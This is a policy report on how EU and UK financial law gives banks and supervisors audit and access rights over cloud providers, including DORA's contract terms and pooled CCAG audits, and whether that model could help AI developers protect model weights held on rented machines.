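# Banks' audit and access rights over cloud providers as a model for AI developers

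## What can a cloud customer see of its provider's security?

Banks in the European Union and the United Kingdom run much of their business on computers owned by a handful of cloud companies. Financial law secures rights for both the banks and their supervisors to inspect those companies. An audit right lets its holder examine a provider's controls and records, and the accompanying access right lets the holder reach the premises, systems, staff and documents needed for the audit. Frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI) rent computing from the same providers and store files on it that would be valuable to a thief, but no comparable law gives them such rights. Whether the banking arrangement would suit AI developers depends partly on what a cloud customer can find out without it.

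### Model weights on rented machines

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They start as random values, and training on a vast amount of text and other data gradually adjusts them until the model's answers are good. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training or being monitored by the developer, and can train it further to remove its refusals to help with, for example, a cyberattack. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

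Developers keep their valuable model weights on other people's machines because few of them own enough machines. Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterwards takes more. The hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing worldwide and already have the chips, buildings and electricity. (Google is also a developer.) A developer can encrypt its weights on disk and on the network. But an ordinary chip can only calculate with numbers it can read, so while the model runs, its weights normally sit unencrypted in the memory of a machine that somebody else operates.

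### Who is responsible for which layer

Cloud companies publish how they divide security work with their customers. The best-known version is the *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS is responsible for everything from the host operating system down to the physical security of the buildings. A customer who rents a virtual machine is responsible for the operating system inside it, the applications, the firewall settings and the data. AWS calls the two halves security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. The split depends on the product. When a customer only stores and retrieves files, AWS runs the operating system as well. Large buyers get the same split. AWS's *Supplier Terms for Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, UK Branch* (2026), written for British government purchasers, include a shared responsibility model as an appendix.

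For model weights, the provider's half is where a customer is most exposed and least able to look. It has several layers:

- **The buildings.** Someone who can reach a server can remove a disk or attach a device to it.
- **The staff.** Engineers who maintain the machines need privileges that no customer's administrator has.
- **Firmware.** This is the low-level software inside chips and circuit boards. It starts before any operating system does, and malicious firmware can be very hard to detect from above.
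- **The virtualisation layer.** This software splits one physical machine among several customers and keeps them apart.
- **The management systems.** Staff and automated tools use these to start, stop, move and repair machines across the whole fleet. A thief who took them over might never need to enter a building.

Providers describe their security precautions, sometimes at length. In the *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, a standard annex to its contracts, Google commits to guarding its data centres around the clock, controlling entry with electronic cards and restricting production servers to a limited number of authorised staff. It logs their access to create an audit trail, but nothing in the standard terms entitles a customer to inspect that trail. Google stores customers' data on shared servers and uses software to separate one customer's data from another's. AWS says that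 a customer "inherits" its physical controls.

### Logs

A customer can directly monitor its own account. Activity logs record who signed in, which files they opened, which machines they started and which settings they changed. Google Cloud counts logging among its optional controls for customers, so some activity is recorded only if the customer has switched logging on.

Such logs are good for detecting the use of a stolen password or misconduct by one of the developer's employees, but poor for detecting anything that happens beneath the customer's virtual machine. If an engineer at the provider copied the memory of a running machine from the host, the virtual machine would not record it, and any trace would be in the provider's own records. Providers have narrowed this gap a little. Google, for instance, offers Access Transparency, which shows customers a log of certain actions that its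 staff take on their content. But Google generates that log too, and customers have no independent way to tell whether it is complete.

### Assurance reports

Customers depend mostly on assurance reports for the layers below the line. An independent auditor produces these reports or certificates, and the provider shows them to many customers. The two most important are SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

SOC 2 is an American format set by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. A "type 2" report covers the design of the controls and whether they worked over a period of time. AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the report's contents as management's description of the system, its written assertion that the description is fair and the controls effective, the auditor's opinion on those assertions, and a description of the auditor's tests and their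 results. The test descriptions and results make a SOC 2 report much more useful than a certificate, because a reader can see which controls the auditor tested and which of them failed.

The auditor assesses whether the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the provider met its own service commitments and system requirements, using the AICPA's general criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. If the provider has promised its customers sensible commercial security, that is what the auditor checks for. The format does not require anyone to ask whether a foreign intelligence service could access the memory of an AI chip.

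The report may also omit subcontractors' controls. When a provider relies on another company for part of the service, AICPA rules let management either include that company's controls in the report or carve them out. If management carves them out, the customer has to find the other company's own report, which may not exist.

Audit reports are also out of date by the time customers receive them. AWS issues a SOC 2 report every six months, about six weeks after the end of the twelve-month period it covers. Just before a new report appears, the latest audited evidence is more than seven months old. That is recent enough for judging whether a company runs an orderly operation, but too old for detecting an intruder.

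ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, meaning the procedures by which an organisation identifies its risks, chooses controls and checks on them. The customer usually sees a certificate and a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls that the provider has decided to apply. Microsoft's *Supplier management overview*, for example, cites the certificate and the relevant line of the statement, alongside the relevant SOC 2 controls, to support the company's claim that it manages the security of its own suppliers. From the certificate and the statement alone, a reader learns that the control exists and that a certifier was satisfied with the system around it, but not how well the control works.

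The certifier's full report rarely circulates, but one on Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software, is publicly available. The 50-page *Assessment Report* by BSI, a British certification company, records an annual surveillance audit that covered at least five standards, one of them in two editions, and relied on samples of evidence. BSI concluded that Microsoft had maintained its management system "to high standards". There is no reason to doubt this, but the audit assessed the management system and did not establish that Microsoft's servers are tamper-proof.

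The provider commissions these audits. In the April 2025 edition of its data protection addendum, Microsoft (2025) promises qualified, independent auditors "at Microsoft's selection and expense". Amazon's wording is nearly identical, and Google also appoints its own auditor. This is not a reason on its own to dismiss the results, since companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and Microsoft commits to disclosing any material findings and fixing them to the auditor's satisfaction. The auditors also get inside, which the customer does not. The more serious limitation for an AI developer is that it has no say in what the auditor examines. It cannot send the auditor to the building that holds its weights, or ask for a test of the firmware on the chips it rents.

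Any AWS customer can download SOC reports and ISO certificates from a self-service portal after accepting the terms. A frontier AI developer therefore has access to much the same documents as a student with a hobby project.

### Standard contract terms

A cloud provider's general terms give a customer little basis for demanding more than documents. In the June edition of the AWS Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026), the provisions on security and on customers' responsibilities contain no right to audit. AWS promises to implement "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content", but it supplies the services "as is", disclaims any warranty that content will be secure, and excludes liability for the value of that content. It caps damages at what the customer paid for the service concerned in the preceding twelve months. (For customers in the EU, these limits do not protect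 AWS against its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct.) AWS may also change the terms at any time by posting a new version.

Audit clauses appear elsewhere, in the annexes on personal data, because privacy law requires them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges a company that processes personal data for someone else to allow audits, including inspections. The three hyperscalers have all met that obligation, but some give customers broader audit rights than others.

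Microsoft goes furthest in allowing audits. If its reports and documentation cannot reasonably meet the customer's obligations under data protection law, an accredited outside firm may conduct a further audit, and Microsoft will give it access to the relevant systems, facilities and documents. The parties must first agree on scope, timing, evidence and fees, though Microsoft may not use this requirement to delay the audit unreasonably. The customer pays all costs, including for Microsoft's staff time. Google Cloud also allows audits and inspections "if required under Applicable Privacy Law", may charge for them, and may object to an auditor it considers unqualified, a competitor or otherwise unsuitable. Where the law does not require an inspection, the customer may still "conduct an audit" by reading Google's certificates and SOC reports.

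Amazon uses the word "audit" even more loosely. Under AWS's (2025) terms for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service run from within the EU, a customer exercises its right to audit by instructing AWS to carry out the audit it already performs every year. The customer may ask for something different, and may terminate the agreement if AWS declines. Other AWS data processing terms use almost the same wording, according to Law Insider's *Customer Audits*, an entry in a database of contract clauses.

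An AI developer could probably use some of these rights to check on its weights, but indirectly. Each right applies to personal data, and weights may not count as that, since lawyers disagree about whether a model trained on personal data contains any. But a developer with European users also holds those users' conversations on the provider's machines, and an audit prompted by the conversations might well cover the same buildings, staff and virtualisation layer. The audit would still be about whether the provider handles personal data lawfully, and a provider that agrees the scope in advance could limit it to that.

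These contract terms also change. Microsoft (2026) lists a November 2026 edition of its addendum as the current one. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reported that the May edition cut the notice customers get before a new AI subcontractor can access their data from six months to 30 days. Customers can temporarily disable the new subcontractor, but Microsoft made the change unilaterally. The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, starting from the standard terms. Most of these contracts are unpublished, and they may be more favorable to the developers.

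### A right in a contract and a power in law

Everything described so far depends on the provider's agreement. A contractual audit right covers only what the contract specifies, and it belongs to the customer, who may never use it. If the provider refuses an audit, the customer can bring a claim or leave. Under the AWS agreement, a claim against the American company generally goes to private arbitration. The agreement gives no general rights to anyone outside it, so a worried government could not invoke the customer's terms itself. Leaving is slow for a customer whose model runs on tens of thousands of the provider's chips.

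A public authority's power over a provider comes from legislation, so it does not depend on the provider's consent. The authority decides when to use that power, can usually punish obstruction, and keeps the findings, which the customer may never see. European data protection authorities, for example, can already demand information from a company that processes personal data and enter its premises. Microsoft acknowledges in its addendum that the audit clause does not affect any supervisory authority's rights under data protection law. The parties could not have removed those rights by contract anyway.

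The law can also combine the two by requiring a customer to obtain certain rights in its contract before it may use the provider. The GDPR does this for personal data. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does it for banks on a larger scale, and requires the contract to give access to the bank's supervisor as well as the bank. A bank that asks a hyperscaler for an inspection clause can therefore truthfully say that the law requires it.

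An AI developer cannot say that about its weights. It can offer money or loyalty for an audit right, or lobby for a law that would put the provider under an authority. The central question is whether AI developers can get either the right or the law, which matters only if such an inspection could detect weaknesses that someone could use to steal the weights.

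## What audit and access rights must a bank's cloud contract contain?

A bank that pays a cloud company to run its payment system still answers to its supervisor if the system fails or leaks data. European supervisors have long held that such a bank must be able to check the work it outsources, and their general guidelines on outsourcing already included a right to audit in 2006. The European Banking Authority (EBA) is the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervision. Its *Draft consultation paper on the guidelines on sound management of third-party risk* (2025) warned against a bank outsourcing so much that it becomes an "empty shell" without the substance to keep its licence.

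### From guidance to law

Cloud computing made the audit right harder to apply. A traditional outsourcing firm might build a system for one bank and let the bank inspect it, whereas a cloud company puts many customers on shared machines and sells them a standard product. The EBA found that banks were unsure what supervisors expected and that this was keeping some off the cloud. It responded in 2017 with *Recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, which applied from 1 July 2018.

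The EBA's recommendations required a bank to have a written agreement that gave the bank, its statutory auditor and anyone else it appointed "full access" to the provider's head offices and operations centres, including the devices, systems, networks and data used for the service. The agreement also had to grant "unrestricted rights of inspection and auditing", and no other contract term could obstruct them. The EBA also suggested encrypting data on disk, on the network and in memory, where a running model's weights are exposed.

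A *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, published by the EBA, described access and audit rights as "usually the most challenging part of the negotiation". Standard contracts left them out, and providers preferred a single audit that they could show to every client. Another response published by the EBA objected that repeated inspections of data centres might create operational risks, and that such broad rights might deter cloud companies from serving banks. The fear that providers would turn banks away was reasonable in 2017, but the largest cloud providers have continued to serve them.

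The EBA's 2017 cloud recommendations were guidance. Supervisors and banks had to "make every effort to comply", but a national supervisor could decline if it gave reasons. In February 2019 the EBA issued further guidance, this time guidelines on every kind of outsourcing. These guidelines repealed the cloud recommendations from 30 September 2019, according to the copy kept by the legal database Better Regulation (2019).

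DORA turned the guidance into law. As an EU regulation, it binds banks directly in every member state, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers "ICT services" (information and communication technology), which include cloud computing and almost any other digital service supplied on a continuing basis. The 2019 guidelines also covered technology suppliers, so the two sets of rules overlapped for a while.

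On 18 September 2026 the EBA published new guidelines, EBA/GL/2026/09, to replace those from 2019. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) that they apply only to non-ICT services and leave technology to DORA. If a supplier provides both ICT and non-ICT services, the bank has to judge whether the ICT part is enough for DORA to apply.

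As of 1 October 2026, the EBA had not said when the new guidelines would take effect, and the 2019 text applies until they do. Once in effect, the new guidelines will cover any non-ICT contract that a bank signs, reviews or amends. Banks will have a two-year transition for existing contracts that support critical or important functions. They get no extra time for cloud contracts, which have had to comply with DORA since January 2025.

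### Terms for every contract, and extra terms for important ones

DORA's main rules on these contracts are in two articles. Article 28 sets rules for how a bank chooses, monitors and leaves a supplier, and Article 30 lists what the contract must contain. The official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law.

Before signing, a bank must decide whether the service supports a critical or important function, one whose failure would seriously harm the bank or its compliance with the law. It must also investigate the provider, look for conflicts of interest and consider whether the contract would make it too dependent on one supplier. It may sign only with a provider that meets "appropriate information security standards", and for critical or important functions it must also consider whether the provider uses the most up-to-date and highest-quality standards. The bank keeps a register of all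 its technology contracts, reports on new ones at least once a year, and tells its supervisor in good time when it plans one for a critical or important function.

The classification decides how much the contract must contain:

| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A complete description, with service levels and rules on subcontracting | Precise performance targets, so that the bank can demand corrections |
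| Location | The regions or countries where the provider works and keeps data, with advance notice of changes | No addition |
| Data | Terms on availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality; return of data if the contract ends or the provider fails | Security measures, tools and policies suited to the bank's regulatory duties |
| Incidents | Help from the provider, free or at a price fixed beforehand | Notice of any development that might materially affect the service |
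| Testing | Conditions for joining the bank's security training | Tested contingency plans; cooperation in simulated attacks on live systems |
| Supervisors | Full cooperation with the bank's authorities | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit |
| The bank's own checks | No audit right required | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit, by the bank or its appointee |
| Ending the contract | Termination rights and minimum notice periods | A transition period during which the provider keeps the service running |

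DORA requires the contract to give the bank its own audit right only when the service supports a critical or important function (the right-hand column). A bank does not need the right to inspect a company that hosts its recruitment pages, for example. If the same company runs the bank's payments, the contract for that service must contain the full set of terms.

The bank itself decides whether a service is important, so a bank that wants to avoid a long negotiation over audit rights has a reason to call the service unimportant. Supervisors can demand the whole register and catch this, but only if they check it.

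### What "unrestricted" covers

Under Article 30(3)(e), the contract must let the bank monitor the provider's performance on an ongoing basis. The central term grants "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the bank, a third party it appoints, and its supervisor. The right to appoint a third party matters because few banks employ people who can examine a hyperscaler's virtualisation layer.

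DORA adds that other contractual arrangements or "implementation policies" must not impede or limit the effective exercise of these rights. Without this rule, a provider could grant broad audit rights in one document and restrict them in another, such as an audit policy on its website that limits visits to a conference room. A bank facing such a policy can argue that the contract does not meet the law.

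The right to copy documents is narrower than the general right of access. Auditors may take copies of relevant documentation on site if it is "critical to the operations" of the provider. This test is odd because it considers the document's importance to the provider rather than to the bank. A list of the engineers who can restart a particular server might matter greatly to the bank without being critical to a company the size of Microsoft. An auditor could still read the list, but the provider could argue against letting them take a copy.

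The provider must also cooperate fully during on-site inspections by the bank, its appointee or the authorities. The contract must include an obligation to give details of the scope, procedures and frequency of audits, but Article 30 does not specify who owes those details to whom. In practice, a provider can use this term to ask for an audit plan before granting access. This is reasonable as long as the provider does not use negotiations over the plan to refuse the audit.

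Article 30 also requires the contract to include a right "to agree on alternative assurance levels if other clients' rights are affected". A bank's auditor cannot inspect a shared server if this would expose another bank's data, so the bank and the provider may agree on different evidence. Because both must agree, the provider cannot decide alone that a certificate is enough. The wording is looser than in 2017, when the EBA asked for alternatives that gave "a similar level of assurance". Article 30 does not repeat the word "similar", so a bank that wants equivalent evidence would be wise to write that into the contract.

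*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) adds detail by setting out what a bank's internal policy on these contracts must contain. The policy must require contracts to give the bank, its auditors and its supervisors effective access to data and premises "relating to the use of" the services. It must also secure a right to test the provider's technology. Before signing, the bank must assess whether the provider consents to terms that make audits, including on-site audits, "effectively possible".

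Under the same regulation, a bank may use certificates and the provider's own audit reports, but may not rely on them alone over time. The European Commission explained that the basic method is an audit by the bank's own auditors or an appointed third party, and that the bank may also use audits shared among customers, or certificates, where appropriate. An ordinary cloud customer usually has only the provider's reports.

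DORA makes one exception, for microenterprises, the smallest firms it covers. They may agree to delegate their audit rights to an independent third party that the provider appoints, and can ask that party for information at any time. Every other financial firm must have its own audit rights, even if the provider has appointed an auditor.

The supervisor's "unrestricted" right still has limits. Recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts read the articles, describes supervisors inspecting a provider on the basis of notices and "subject to the protection of confidential information" (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, 2022).

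National law can also prevent a supplier from granting a bank unrestricted access. In November 2024, the ESAs (the three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and markets) received a question about Finnish telecoms companies. These companies could not promise such access because Finnish law restricts who may see the data that passes through their networks. The authorities rejected the question, which EIOPA lists as *DORA 134* (2024), because their question service does not deal with doubts about whether the law itself is correct. Banks and their Finnish suppliers must therefore resolve the conflict themselves. Cloud companies might well raise similar objections when an audit involves data that another country's law protects.

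### How often, and what happens after a bad result

Article 28 requires the bank to decide in advance how often it will audit and which areas it will cover, based on risk and commonly accepted audit standards. If the service is technically complex, the bank must verify that its auditors have the skills to examine it. Providers prefer a predictable schedule, which raises the question of whether a contract may limit audits to, say, one a year.

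The ESAs addressed limits on audit frequency in September 2025, in a reply that ESMA published as *Audit frequency limitations* (2025). A contract may cap the number of audits if the bank has agreed to the cap and the provider has not imposed it. The cap must not stop the bank from auditing according to risk, and the contract must still allow an unscheduled audit when the bank finds one necessary, for example because it doubts that the provider is performing the contract properly. A yearly limit can therefore apply to routine audits, but a provider cannot use it to refuse an audit to a bank that has just learned of a break-in.

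It may be hard to tell a cap that a bank agreed to from one that the provider imposed, and the answer gives no test for doing so. If every large provider offers the same yearly cap and a small bank accepts it, the bank has still agreed in the ordinary legal sense. The requirement to allow unscheduled audits is more useful, because a bank can check for it by reading the contract.

If an audit goes badly, the bank's last resort is to leave. Article 28 requires that the bank be able to terminate in four situations:

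- The provider significantly breaches the law or the contract.
- Monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter how the provider performs the service, such as a material change in its situation.
- The provider shows "evidenced weaknesses" in managing technology risk, particularly in protecting the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability of data.
- The supervisor can no longer supervise the bank effectively because of the contract.

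The ground about weaknesses is the most interesting for security because the bank can invoke it without waiting for a theft or proving that the provider broke a promise. An audit report is an obvious way to supply evidence of a weakness.

A right to leave is of little use to a bank that cannot move its systems, so DORA also requires exit arrangements. For critical or important functions, the bank must identify alternatives and test its exit plan, and the provider must keep the service running during an adequate transition period. The Delegated Regulation adds that exit plans must be "realistic" and "feasible". Moving a bank's core systems off a hyperscaler without interrupting card payments is harder than writing a plan, so few providers will take a threat to leave seriously unless the bank has rehearsed the move.

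### The British version

Banks in the United Kingdom follow a similar scheme on a different legal basis. In March 2021 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published supervisory statement SS2/21, *Outsourcing and third party risk management*. The statement sets out how the PRA expects firms to meet its outsourcing rules, and the PRA expected them to comply by 31 March 2022. It uses "material outsourcing" where DORA refers to "critical or important functions".

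For material outsourcing, the PRA also expects full access and unrestricted audit rights for the bank, its auditors and the regulator. It describes in more detail than Article 30 what an auditor might want to see, including the provider's data-security policies and, where appropriate, the results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into the provider's systems. The PRA also mentions access to the provider's staff and external auditors. This list is more useful to a bank in a dispute over scope than the word "unrestricted".

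Both regimes allow substitutes when an on-site audit would endanger other customers. The PRA expects the substitute to give equivalent assurance and the bank to keep its right to go on site. It also expects a bank to tell it when a provider in a material arrangement is unable or unwilling to accept terms that the bank needs for compliance. A provider that refuses such terms may get the same complaint from several banks.

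### An example: who can reach the bank's keys?

Suppose a bank runs its payment system on a large cloud provider's servers and encrypts its customers' records. The provider's key-management service stores the keys that decrypt those records. The bank wants to know which of the provider's engineers and automated systems could use or copy the keys, and whether they could do so without the bank finding out. An AI developer that encrypts its model weights could ask the same questions.

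The bank first classifies the key management service. The service supports payments, which are a critical function, so the contract must contain the Article 30(3)(e) rights. If the provider argues that key management is a separate, minor product, the bank can reply that its payments stop when the keys become unavailable. The contract must also include confidentiality terms, so weak control over access to the keys may breach the contract as well as being an audit finding.

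The provider will probably point first to its SOC 2 report, which may cover controls over administrators' access. Under the Delegated Regulation, the bank may use that report only if it covers the systems and key controls that the bank has identified, is not obsolete, and includes a test of whether the controls worked in practice. The bank must have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope in future reports, within reason, for example if the auditor sampled approvals for engineers but left out the automated tools that repair machines. If the bank cannot wait for the next report, it can use its right to its own audit.

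Next comes the audit plan. The bank names an outside firm that understands key-management hardware and asks to see:

- the list of job roles and software accounts with access to the key service,
- the approvals for a sample of those roles,
- the logs of a sample period, and
- the settings that prevent an engineer from exporting a key.

The provider can legitimately exclude services that the bank does not use, since the rights relate to the services in the contract. It can also require auditors to follow safety rules and object to a test that might interrupt the service for everyone. But it cannot rely on an internal policy that forbids customers to see access lists if doing so would defeat the audit.

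Banks and providers could also disagree about fees. Article 30 requires the provider to help with incidents free or at a price fixed in advance, but it has no such rule for audits. A provider may therefore charge for its engineers' time. A high enough fee would surely "impede" the right to audit, but DORA does not define how high.

On site, the most serious obstacle is likely to be the logs. The engineers who manage this bank's keys also manage those of thousands of other customers, and one log may record all of it, so the provider may invoke other clients' rights. The two sides could agree that the provider filters the log while the auditor watches, or that an independent auditor reads the complete log and reports only what concerns the bank. A written assurance from the provider would be much weaker, and the bank does not have to agree to it. If the provider runs the filter, though, the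 auditor has to trust that it removed only other customers' entries.

Suppose the auditor then reports that forty engineers have permanent access to the machines that run the key service, though most need it for only a few hours a year. The bank must record its assessment and use it to update its view of the risk. Its policy must set out how it responds to shortcomings and how it checks that they are fixed within a defined time. It could ask the provider to replace permanent access with temporary approvals, or move the keys to equipment the bank controls. If the provider does nothing, the report may count as evidence of a weakness that justifies ending the contract.

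Neither Article 28 nor Article 30 allows the bank to order the provider to change its staffing. The bank can hold the provider to the contract, reduce its own exposure or leave. The audit also covers only the period the auditor examined, and an engineer might gain new access the following week.

### Why a duty on the bank puts pressure on the provider

The bank is responsible for having these clauses in its contract. This may weaken it in negotiation, because it needs the clauses and the provider does not. Experience before DORA gives some support to this view. Recital 28, which appears in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), describes financial firms struggling to negotiate terms suited to their regulation, and to enforce access and audit rights even when their contracts contained them.

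The legal requirement strengthens a bank's negotiating position. An ordinary customer who asks for inspection rights can expect the provider to offer a discount or a longer report instead, and may accept. A bank that accepts that trade for a critical function breaks the law, so the provider must include the clause if the contract is to be lawful. The bank cannot trade away its supervisor's access either.

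The duty also applies to every bank in the EU, along with insurers and investment firms. A provider might let a single bank go elsewhere rather than grant it access, but refusing all of these firms would mean losing a large and wealthy industry to any competitor that accepted the clause. Once a provider has drafted the terms and set up an audit procedure, offering them to another bank costs relatively little. Morrison Foerster advises suppliers of important services to expect regulated customers to request contract amendments, and to consider preparing for these requests.

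Google Cloud and Microsoft publish guides that compare their financial-services contract terms with the European rules, requirement by requirement. Google's terms grant audit, access and information rights to regulated customers, their supervisors and anyone those customers or supervisors appoint. Microsoft's Financial Services Amendment lets a customer's regulator examine its cloud services, including on Microsoft's premises. AWS also has a financial-services addendum.

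These addenda are good evidence that the legal duty gets the required terms into signed contracts. Providers also had commercial reasons to attract banks, so the law may not be the only cause. But the terms closely follow the regulators' requirements, and providers offer them to customers of any size because those customers are regulated. A small savings bank can ask for them by citing Article 30.

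The pressure is weaker on the detailed terms. The provider usually writes the first draft of the addendum, including the rules on notice, scope, confidentiality and fees. A bank that already runs its payments on the provider's machines cannot easily leave over a disputed clause, and its supervisor is unlikely to want the payments switched off. Once the contract is signed, the bank still has to pay for skilled auditors and insist on sending them.

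## How do banks audit a cloud provider together?

A large cloud provider may have hundreds of banks and insurers as customers, and each one that runs something important on the provider's machines needs an audit right. If they all audited separately, the provider would host one team after another, most of them asking the same questions about the same staff and buildings. Answering them would take engineers away from running the provider's systems.

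Separate audits could also put the provider's other customers at risk. Auditors enter shared buildings, watch administrators at work and read logs that may cover many companies. They take away notes on the provider's defences that could help an attacker. Each extra audit gives more people this access and leaves another set of notes on another bank's computers.

Many financial firms could not audit a cloud provider like AWS or Microsoft on their own. Deutsche Börse runs the Frankfurt stock exchange and owns two banks, but in *Agile with compliance* its cloud lead, Tuffers, called it "a pretty small institute" and said such an audit would be far too big for it.

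In a pooled audit, several customers examine the provider together and share the work and findings. The EBA accepted pooled audits in the draft of its 2017 cloud guidance, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' report *EBA backs 'pooled audits' for banks in new cloud outsourcing guidance*.

In *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)*, Deutsche Börse managers Girg and Bahnemann (2018) illustrated the saving with two institutions whose separate audits each take the provider 100 units of effort. If 80 of those units are the same for both, the provider can do that work once and the other 20 units twice, for a total of 120 instead of 200. The saving grows with the number of customers. On the same assumptions, audits by 40 institutions would take 880 units instead of 4,000.

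These numbers are only an illustration, but practice offers some support. Internal auditors in Britain ran a pilot pooled audit of Google that covered its planned scope with "significant savings" over separate audits, according to the Chartered IIA's *Heads of internal audit virtual forum*, a note of a professional meeting.

### The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group

The best-known pooled audits are those of the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), a joint body of European banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms. Deutsche Börse, which wanted to use American cloud providers, started the group in June 2017. Its regulators were sceptical but supportive, and according to Tuffers they insisted that it obtain an unrestricted right to audit and use that right. Tuffers said of the providers that the first request for a full audit was "not compatible with their culture". The group developed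 its format in workshops with the providers and the regulator.

CCAG tested the format on AWS in the second half of 2017 and carried out its first full audit, of Microsoft's Azure cloud, in 2018 (Deutsche Börse Group, *Deutsche Börse and Microsoft reach a significant milestone for cloud adoption*, 2019). It later audited Google too, and Tuffers describes yearly audits of all three providers.

CCAG's membership has grown quickly. In 2019 Deutsche Börse was pooling audit capacity with eight other institutions, according to Deutsche Börse Group's *Deutsche Börse moves on with its cloud strategy*. CCAG had 39 members by April 2021, according to Google's *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021), and AWS put the number at more than 50 in January 2024. CCAG announces each audit in advance, and the members that want to take part form a team.

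### How an audit runs

Girg and Bahnemann set out the group's procedure as it stood in April 2018. CCAG may have changed some of it since.

CCAG and the provider first agree on a rough scope and date, and CCAG then invites interested institutions to join. CCAG has no audit right of its own, so each institution must already be a customer with an unrestricted audit right in its own contract. The group's coordinator sends the provider the list of participants, and the provider confirms that each holds the right.

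The provider then signs waivers of its confidentiality agreements. Without these waivers, one bank's auditor could not show another bank's auditor what the provider had disclosed. Because the provider could delay the waivers, it has some control over a pooled audit that it would not have over a single bank's audit.

Next, the participants sign an agreement for that audit, rank the most severe risks and write a detailed plan. They send the provider a letter with the scope, timing, participants' names and a first request for documents. Fieldwork follows, partly remote and partly on site, and includes inspections of data centres and operations centres.

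The auditors collect evidence and write a report of factual observations. The provider can check the facts before the report is final. Each institution then judges for itself what the observations mean, because a weakness in one service may matter a lot to a bank that uses that service for payments and very little to an insurer that does not. Either the institution or the group presses the provider to fix the problem. At Deutsche Börse, Tuffers's own team has to "chase the cloud service providers" for fixes.

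According to Girg and Bahnemann, CCAG concentrates on the provider's side of the shared responsibility model, including its staff and the virtualisation layer. An AI developer depends on most of the same layers. The auditors choose topics using the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

In 2023 the auditors of AWS chose topics such as identity and access management, logging, and encryption and key management. They looked at particular services, including AWS's rented virtual machines, and particular regions, including Frankfurt. AWS reported in July 2025 that the 2024 audit also covered the control of privileged users and whether AWS could detect security incidents and preserve evidence of them.

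Under the 2018 rules, each participating institution had to supply at least one auditor and a legal contact. CCAG decided against hiring an accounting firm to do the whole audit. Members could bring in outside auditors, but only under their own direction. The participants divide the control areas among themselves, so one bank's auditor might spend the whole project on encryption keys while another's examines how the provider hires and dismisses staff.

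The group planned the 2018 Azure audit to run from February to about July, with the first two or three months for preparation. Google's 2020 audit took about six months and was entirely remote because of the pandemic. AWS's 2024 audit ran from February to December, and the auditors did all the fieldwork on site, at one location in Europe and one in North America. These periods include planning and reporting, so the auditors spend much less time with the provider's engineers.

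**Costs.** In 2018 each institution paid for its own staff and travel. BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*, a webinar announcement featuring CCAG auditors from Commerzbank, refers to a "compensation structure" that reflects the collective effort. This suggests members who contribute less may now pay those who contribute more, but the announcement gives no amounts. Ireland's banking federation told the European Central Bank (ECB) that many suppliers waive their charges for audits, so cloud providers may not bill banks for all of their costs.

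CCAG does not appear to publish its membership list, fees or current rules. Its audit findings are confidential, and AWS says only the participants and their regulators receive them. Outsiders therefore know which topics the auditors examined but not what they found, how serious it was or whether the provider fixed it.

### Each bank remains responsible

EIOPA's *DORA 252*, the ESAs' reply to a question submitted in July 2025, addresses whether a bank that joins a pool can hand over responsibility for the audit along with the work. The question concerned a technology supplier owned entirely by the financial firms that used it. The firms wanted one independent auditor to examine the supplier regularly for all of them, with the supplier's general meeting making the final choice of auditor. Each firm would keep the right to do its own audit in exceptional circumstances, such as after a major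 incident.

The ESAs answered that DORA permits pooled audits, especially where several firms depend on the same supplier. But each firm's management body remains ultimately responsible for approving the auditor and for the frequency, scope and method of the audits. The firms may coordinate their decisions however they like, as long as each management body can still make sure that its own firm complies.

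Each firm must also keep the right to request changes to the audit clauses in its contract, and the right to audit alone whenever it considers that more appropriate, not only in exceptional circumstances. A bank that is outvoted on the scope of a joint audit cannot justify a gap to its supervisor by citing the majority's decision. It has to either accept the scope as good enough for its own risks or examine the missing part itself.

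Nor can a bank avoid audits indefinitely by reading certificates and the provider's own audit reports, though the European Commission's Delegated Regulation does not say how long it may rely on them alone. Even as partial evidence, they must meet more conditions than those on coverage, age and testing. The bank must also:

- be satisfied with the provider's audit plan,
- be satisfied that the certifier or auditor is competent and works to widely recognised standards,
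- ensure that future editions also cover the key systems and controls, and
- have a contractual right to carry out both individual and pooled audits at its discretion, at the agreed frequency.

A bank may use a cloud provider's certificates as evidence only if its contract allows pooled audits. This helps a bank whose provider dislikes pooled audits, because a provider that wants customers to use its certificates has a reason to allow pooling.

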